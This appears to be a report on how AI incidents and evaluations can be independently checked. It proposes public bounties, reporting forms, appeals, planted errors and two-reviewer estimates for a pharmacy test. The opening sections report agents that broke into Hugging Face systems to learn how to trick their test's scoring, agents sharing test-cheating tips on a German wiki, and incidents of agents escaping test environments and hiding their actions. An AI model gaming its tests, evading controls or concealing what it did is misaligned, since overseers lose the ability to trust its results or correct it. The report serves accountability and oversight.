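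Hugging Face seems to have been wrong about the agents' motive. It believed that they had broken in to steal the answers to their test, a natural conclusion since the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. The METR and Redwood investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. A victim's logs can confirm what happened and when, but they are much less useful for establishing motive.

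Hugging Face's logs don't show what OpenAI's staff knew. Jackson and Ford list several warnings that OpenAI missed, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The public knows about these warnings because OpenAI disclosed them. If there were others, the logs would not reveal them.

Hugging Face's account wasn't completely independent either. OpenAI contributed to the technical timeline, and Hugging Face had weaknesses in its own security to explain. Hugging Face also quietly revised its text, and Forlini noticed the change. The revision made clear that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and had not hacked Modal itself.

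### An incident that outsiders found

In September 2026 a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective exposed another incident without help from OpenAI. AI agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to share tips on cheating in tests. The wiki's edit history is public, so the researchers could examine more than 15,000 edits that agents had made. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

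The group also noticed that the activity had stopped suddenly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that the company's staff had found out. The evidence was circumstantial, but unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. The company said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for deciding which ones to report.

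The researchers published their data, and Willison converted it into a database that anyone can download or search online. A reader who thinks the researchers blamed OpenAI for someone else's edits can examine the edits and argue the point. Readers of the Hugging Face inquiry have no comparable way to challenge it.

Crowd checking worked here because the agents left their messages on a public website, and even then it was slow. The wiki's moderators were deleting pages in June, about three months before the public learned who was responsible. If the agents had used a private server, outsiders would probably never have known.

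### Who controls an independent review

Readers can judge a review's independence better by asking who selects the reviewers, who pays them, who sets the scope and who controls publication than by asking whether the reviewers work for somebody else, which is a common reason for calling a review independent. A review can be independent in some of these ways but not others. The table applies the four questions to the Hugging Face inquiry, to the review by Claude that Anthropic included in its August 2026 risk report, and to a US air-accident investigation.

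| | Hugging Face inquiry | Claude's review | US air-accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewers? | OpenAI | Anthropic | A government agency |
| Who pays? | Not OpenAI, apart from free use of its models | Anthropic | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | Anthropic | The agency |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact | Anthropic | The agency |

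Payment may have mattered least at OpenAI, though it gets the most attention. The investigators used their free model access for the inquiry itself, so it gave them little reason to please the company. The hope of being invited to the next inquiry gave them a much stronger reason. The inquiry's scope probably mattered most, because even honest reviewers who resist pressure to soften a finding can't report on records they never saw.

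Control over publication can vary even between the same two organizations. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the post it published. The 2026 arrangement was better for readers because, although OpenAI could remove information, the investigators could tell the public whether the removals mattered. Anthropic had kept a veto over METR's review of its February 2026 risk report.

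In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR concluded from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason for secrecy if faster progress is dangerous. But the redactions leave readers with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

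METR could still publish a conclusion that didn't suit Anthropic. That month it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So a company that controls the evidence doesn't necessarily control the verdict. But for readers, such a verdict is closer to expert testimony than to a published result. How much they should trust it depends on METR's record and on whether METR would have said so if the redactions had made its summary misleading.

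Claude's review of the August report fails all four tests, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, ran it, decided what to ask it and published the answer. Anthropic also trained Claude, which may share the blind spots of the models in the report. But Claude has no job or return invitation at stake, and its review included some criticism of the company.

Such a review would be more useful if readers could tell how Anthropic had produced it. A company can run a model many times and publish only the mildest answer, which it can't easily do with METR. Publishing the instructions and every run would prevent this. Outsiders can also repeat the review on the public text, using Claude or a rival's model, to see whether other serious concerns come up, but they can't do this for material that Anthropic left out of the report.

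### The comparison with air accidents

Wildeford's comparison with a plane crash suggests an alternative to voluntary inquiries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents without needing an invitation from the airline, and it can demand documents and testimony. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate subcommittee's hearing on AI agents on 30 September, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

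The NTSB makes manufacturers parties to its investigations and has them work under its direction, because it usually needs their engineers, who know the aircraft better than anyone else. Something similar could work for AI, where most of the people who understand a model's training work for its developer. Under the NTSB's system, OpenAI's staff could have given investigators the same help they gave in August, but OpenAI would not have chosen the questions.

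Aviation law also reduces the legal risk of cooperating with investigators. US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to rely on other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents might make companies more forthcoming, but it would also prevent victims of a reckless company from using the most thorough account of what it did as evidence.

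The comparison with air-accident investigation is weaker on evidence and speed. Airliners must carry flight recorders that survive a crash and record a standard set of measurements, so investigators know which data to expect. AI developers decide what to log and how long to keep it. Air-accident investigations also commonly take a year or more, which is acceptable when the same type of aircraft will fly for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so findings that arrive after a year may concern a model that nobody uses. METR's suggestion of a quick, narrow inquiry followed by a fuller one addresses the delay reasonably well, if the fuller inquiry takes place.

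### Public databases and legal duties

Aviation authorities also learn from comparing many accidents. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions. This is close to the crowd model, and it makes incidents easier to find and compare. But most of its entries rely on news coverage, so it can't include an incident that a company has kept to itself.

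Many incidents appear to stay inside the companies. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. A public database would probably have missed many of these incidents. Because the companies took part voluntarily, 44 is a poor guide to the total.

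Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather not discuss. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 55 says only that they must do so "without undue delay". The exact deadlines, which Nolan gives as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but wouldn't say when.

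California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

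The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or on the German wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover these events. The deception clause is open to argument, but a company that preferred not to report would have a plausible excuse.

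OpenAI responded to the wiki affair by promising a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. Johnston wanted the law to cover them instead, and recent events support that view. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer, and the public learned about the wiki from outsiders.

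Even a broader duty to report wouldn't give outsiders much to check. Reports under both laws go to officials, and California exempts them from its public-records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the details and removes the names. That will help people count incidents, but a reader who suspects a company has described one wrongly won't be able to identify it there.

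## How a developer could invite checks on a published evaluation

An evaluation is easier to open to outsiders than an incident log because the developer can decide, before running the test, what outsiders will see. Several organizations already do parts of this, mostly for other purposes.

### Existing bounties and reporting schemes

AI developers pay outsiders mainly to find security holes and ways to misuse their products. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Its listed categories don't include errors in evaluations. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, but a wrong score in a system card would rarely qualify. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 schemes for reporting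 AI problems. The four that belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all for vulnerabilities or safety incidents.

Benchmark makers have come closer. In early 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety ran a bounty for errors in Humanity's Last Exam. They paid only the first person to report each major error and promised a public list of the reports under review. They alone judged the reports, and they disqualified anyone who posted a question or an error elsewhere. The later review by Zhai and colleagues showed that many errors remained after the bounty.

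The nearest precedent for a developer inviting challenges to its own claims took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI asked visitors to find behaviour that contradicted the model card of its language model OLMo. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it works. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400. One participant noticed that the card could be read as recommending OLMo for legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The institute changed the card to rule out that use.

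Outside AI, the ERROR project at the University of Bern pays specialists to check influential psychology papers. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus that grows with the severity of any errors they find, up to 2,500 francs. The project needs the authors' permission and data, and by August 2024 authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 selected papers.

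The table sets these practices beside a proposal for AI developers.

| Step | Existing practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside knows enough | DEF CON let anyone take part; ERROR picks specialists | Do both for the same evaluation |
| They can see the error | Humanity's Last Exam published most of its questions | Release a random sample of items, with transcripts and scoring code |
| Enough people look | ERROR pays for the check as well as the errors | Also publish who checked what |
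| Someone sorts the objections | DEF CON reviewers did quick checks before slow ones | Add deadlines and an outside appeal |
| The correction reaches readers | Developers publish dated changelogs | Credit the finder and give the old and new figures |

### What to release

Suppose a developer wants to sell its model to pharmacies, so it publishes a 200-item test in which the model has to say whether two drugs are safe to take together. The developer announced in advance that the model would need to get 180 items (90%) right to pass. The model gets 184 (92%) right, and the developer reports a pass.

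The developer first has to state what the result is supposed to show. McGregor and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model violates its developer's intentions unless the developer has stated them. A critic can test the claim that "our model correctly answers at least 90% of common questions about drug interactions," but "our model is good with medicines" is too vague to disprove.

The developer should also publish the sample size and the number of runs, which is easy to do. With 200 items, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind could be 88%. A reader could point this out without seeing any of the items. Publishing the result for each item and the software settings would help others repeat the test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes an international effort to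 make such results easier to compare and reuse.

Questions about drug interactions aren't hazardous, so the company could release all 200 if it were willing to retire the test. If it wants to use the test again, it could release a random 40. If 10 of the 200 questions were faulty, a random 40 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Readers could also estimate the total number of faulty questions from the sample. Three in 40 would suggest about 15 in 200, although the real number could easily be half or twice that.

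The company shouldn't choose which 40 items to release. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the whole test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an item, and then let a later public lottery draw decide. Reviewers could also use the statistical method of Truong and colleagues to find other items that look suspicious. Readers should count those separately, because items chosen for looking suspicious will have errors more often than items in the test as a whole.

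Transcripts matter for the right answers as well as the wrong ones. The company's staff will look hardest at the 16 items the model got wrong, because a faulty reference answer there has lowered the model's score. A faulty reference answer among the other 184 may have given the model a point it didn't deserve, and the company has less reason to look for it.

### Whom to ask and what to pay for

An open invitation could reach a hospital pharmacist who knows that the advice on a particular drug changed last year. But volunteers will probably leave many items unread, so the company also needs two pharmacists who had no part in writing the test to review all 200. At 15 minutes an item and $100 an hour, each reviewer would take 50 hours and cost $5,000. As in the ERROR project, they should get this fee whether or not they find anything. In return, they should report which items they checked and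 how.

Ian Hussey, who helps lead ERROR, told Nature that suitable reviewers are often doctoral students or junior researchers, who may harm their careers by criticising someone more established. A company could reduce that risk by letting reviewers and volunteers stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 schemes in the FLARE-AI survey allow. The invitation should also include the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

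Bonuses for errors are harder to design. At DEF CON, the judges wanted evidence that OLMo failed systematically, but most participants sent in a single bad answer and were disappointed when the judges rejected it. The judges then offered $50 for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants responded with large numbers of jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, which they could mass-produce and submit for $50 each. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

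McGregor and colleagues still thought the small payments had been worthwhile. One security engineer started with single examples, learned what the judges wanted, and then won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. In the pharmacy example, the company might pay $50 for each confirmed faulty item, up to ten per person, and split another $1,000 among the finders if those items together were enough to overturn the pass.

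### A form instead of an essay

In his 2011 talk grading pro-am journalism, Rosen urged organisers to move from "write us a post" to "fill out this form". He was thinking of the one visitor in ten who might contribute occasionally but would never write an article. In the comments on PressThink, he gave the example of finding out where the phone company Verizon offered its FIOS service in New York's East Village. Residents could report what happened when they asked for it at their own address, without needing to know anything else about the subject.

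One commenter thought a form would put people off, since anyone who cared enough to write would want to do it their own way. Rosen replied that the form was for people who wouldn't otherwise contribute and wasn't a substitute for writing posts. A pharmacist who knows that one reference answer is out of date is in much the same position as the East Village resident. She can correct it in five minutes, but she isn't going to write a critique of the whole evaluation.

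A form for the pharmacy test might look like this.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim disputed | The item number, or the page and sentence | Item 137, reference answer "safe" |
| Part at fault | Question, reference answer, scoring, calculation, conclusion or missing information | Reference answer |
| Evidence | A source, a calculation or a transcript | The current label for one of the drugs warns against the combination |
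| How to reproduce it | Steps another person can follow, including any attempts that didn't show the problem | Read the label's section on interactions |
| Effect on the conclusion | None, changes the score, could change the conclusion, or don't know | Score falls from 184 to 183; still a pass |
| Publication and interests | Whether the objection is already public, and any tie to the company or a rival | Not public; no ties |

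The form asks about failed attempts because someone could run a prompt 50 times and report only the three worst replies. DEF CON's software prevented this by logging every prompt and answer. People who find an omission won't have anything to reproduce, so the form should let them enter a question for the company instead, such as how many times it ran each item.

The form should ask for only a rough category of error. Zhai and colleagues sorted faults in Humanity's Last Exam into 19 categories, with five for the question, ten for the worked solution and four for the answer. That detail helps people repair a test, but asking volunteers for it would drive them away. The staff who sort the objections can add it later.

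Asking how an error affects the conclusion helps the company decide what to read first. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* graded 38 errors that medical journals had corrected. Six were major, meaning they affected a study's conclusions, while 20 were minor and 12 trivial. But grading errors one at a time can mislead. In the pharmacy test, no single faulty item can overturn the pass, because the model has four points to spare. Removing five undeserved points would lower the score to 179, a fail, even though each error would look minor by itself. The company therefore has to recalculate the score after every confirmed correction.

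The FLARE-AI form is for reporting flaws in AI systems, and a wrong reference answer in an evaluation isn't a flaw in the model. Reporters first state whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They also identify the system and describe the flaw and the harm it could do. None of the listed fields covers which published claim is wrong or how the developer's conclusion would change.

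Its design is still worth copying. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws want a short form, while recipients want a lot of detail. They compromised on a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, where later questions depend on earlier answers. Testers also asked for an "unknown" option. The system can send one report to several companies at once. This would be useful for evaluations too, since a faulty item in a public benchmark affects every developer that quotes a score on it.

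### Replies, appeals and corrections

Sorting should start with the checks that take the least effort. At DEF CON, judges fully reviewed a report only after it had passed quicker checks. They sent most reports back at the first stage, where volunteers helped people improve them. In the pharmacy example, software could use the item numbers to group duplicates, and an employee could then follow the steps for reproducing the error. Only the remaining objections that needed expert judgement would go to a pharmacist.

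The company should promise to acknowledge each objection within three working days and decide on it within 14, or 30 if it needs a specialist. If the company misses the date, the objection should appear on a public list as unanswered. People should also be free to publish their objections at any time. A wrong reference answer about two drugs doesn't help an attacker, so there is no need to keep it secret while the company fixes it, as security researchers usually do with security flaws. Reviewers who have seen the 160 unreleased items could describe a fault without quoting the item.

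Someone outside the company should hear appeals. Longpre and colleagues describe the DEF CON judges as an independent panel, but the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. A pharmacists' professional association could name an arbiter before the invitation opens. The company would pay the association in advance and have no say over what the arbiter publishes. The arbiter couldn't force the company to change its report, but readers could see that an outside expert disagreed with it.

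When the company accepts an objection, it should correct the text and add a changelog entry that a reader can understand without looking anything up. For item 137, the entry would give the old and new reference answers, the change in score from 92% to 91.5%, the dates of the objection and the correction, and the name of the pharmacist who found the error, if she agrees. LayerLens, a company that publishes evaluations of AI models, already promises to credit every finding about its tests and to leave visible any issue it can't fix. Giving credit costs the company no money, and it gives a junior researcher something to show an employer.

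### Planting known errors

None of this shows how many errors the company's checkers miss. To estimate that, someone independent could alter 10 items in the copies sent to the chosen reviewers and count how many they catch. The errors would appear only in those copies, because the company can't put false figures in a public safety document. The reviewers would know that their copies contained planted errors, but not how many or where.

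Suppose a reviewer finds four of the 10 planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, she has found about 40% of the real errors too, so there are about 30 of them. With only 10 planted errors, this estimate is rough, because a reviewer who normally finds 40% could easily find two or six of the 10.

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting errors in papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 for the same study. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment with eight planted errors in which no reviewer found more than five. If one reviewer finds 2.6 of nine errors, two working independently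 should find about half, and five should find about 82%. So the pharmacy test may still contain errors even if a careful specialist reports none.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. Every checker will notice "safe" swapped for "dangerous" on a well-known drug combination, but a real error might be advice that was correct until last year. Whoever plants the errors should copy the kinds of mistakes that earlier audits have found.

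### Comparing two reviewers

The company can also estimate how many errors were missed without planting any, by comparing what two independent reviewers find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed.

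Suppose one pharmacist finds 12 errors in the test, the other finds 9, and 6 are on both lists. The second pharmacist found half of the first one's 12. If those 12 are typical, she found half of all the errors, so there are about 18 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of shared errors, here 12 × 9 / 6 = 18. Together the pharmacists found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different errors, so about three remain.

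For small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. The formula, as given in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), gives 13 × 10 / 7 − 1, or about 17.6. The difference between the two formulas is unimportant here, because a small change in the overlap affects the estimate far more. If the pharmacists had found four errors in common instead of six, the simple formula would have given 27.

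The number of errors still unfound affects whether the model passes. Suppose nine of the 15 errors wrongly gave the model a point, three wrongly took one away, and three didn't affect its score. The corrected score is 184 − 9 + 3 = 178, or 89%, which is a fail. Three more errors could put the score anywhere from 175 to 181, so the model probably fails but could still pass.

The estimate will be too low if both reviewers find the same easy errors. For example, a test might have 40 errors: 10 easy ones that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones that each reviewer has only a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer will find 11 errors, 8 easy and 3 hard. They will share about 6.7, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18. The large overlap makes it seem that the reviewers have found nearly everything, when about 25 errors remain.

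Other mistakes push the estimate up. If three of the first pharmacist's 12 errors were false alarms that the second didn't report, the correct calculation would be 9 × 9 / 6, or 13.5. The company should therefore count only confirmed errors. The estimate would also be too high if the company failed to notice that two differently worded objections were about the same error, or if the reviewers had divided the items between them and so had little chance to find the same errors.

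*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being more skilled. These models need more data, though, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate in software inspections at four inspectors. With two reviewers, the company would do better to choose people with different training and to plant errors as well. In the example, the planted errors suggested a total of about 30 errors, while the overlap suggested 18. A gap like that would be a warning that the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Planted errors are also the only guide when neither reviewer finds any real errors, because the overlap formula can't produce an estimate in that case.

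The same comparison can also measure how well the open invitation works. If the chosen reviewers confirm three errors among the 40 public items and the public has independently reported only one of them, the company has some reason to think that volunteers are missing most of the errors they could find.

### Costs and ways to game the scheme

The two reviewers would cost $10,000, and the arbiter and bonuses might add a few thousand more. If 60 objections came in, sorting them at 20 minutes each would take another 20 hours of staff time. ERROR has a lower budget of 250,000 francs for 100 planned papers, or 2,500 francs each. A large developer could easily afford to check one test this way, but a system card can contain dozens. The developer could start with the evaluations that its release decision depends on, and add one or two chosen at random so that its staff never know which tests outsiders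 will examine.

Bonuses encourage trivial objections, especially now that AI can write them. A cap on small payments helps, and so would a reputation system that can filter reports by the sender's record, like the one run by Bugcrowd, which handled payments at DEF CON. But a strict filter would exclude a pharmacist who has sent only one correction, so staff should still read every objection but use the sender's record to decide the order.

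Rivals could send in dozens of plausible objections just before a product launch, or report only the errors whose correction would lower a competitor's score. The company should ask people to declare their interests but judge each objection on its evidence, because interested parties are sometimes right. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that checks blockchain software for security flaws, examined OpenAI's EVMBench without an invitation. It warned that the benchmark relied mainly on public audits from 2024 and 2025, so a model might remember a flaw instead of finding it. The same article promotes the firm's record of more than 900 audits, but that doesn't affect whether the warning is correct. Because rivals may report errors selectively, the company has another reason to pay reviewers to check every item, since they will also find errors that wrongly lowered the model's score.

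The developer can game the scheme too. It could invite checks only on a test that it knows is sound, or impose secrecy rules like those of the Humanity's Last Exam bounty to silence critics. It could also issue an open invitation, do little to publicise it, and then advertise that nobody had found a mistake. On 6 August 2026 LayerLens's page of outside findings listed no open or fixed issues, which could mean that the test was sound, that the invitation was new or that nobody had looked. A company can avoid that ambiguity by reporting the checks along with the result. For example, it could report that two pharmacists checked all 200 items and caught 40% of the planted errors. This is less flattering than "no errors reported", but a hospital could use it to judge how far to trust the score.
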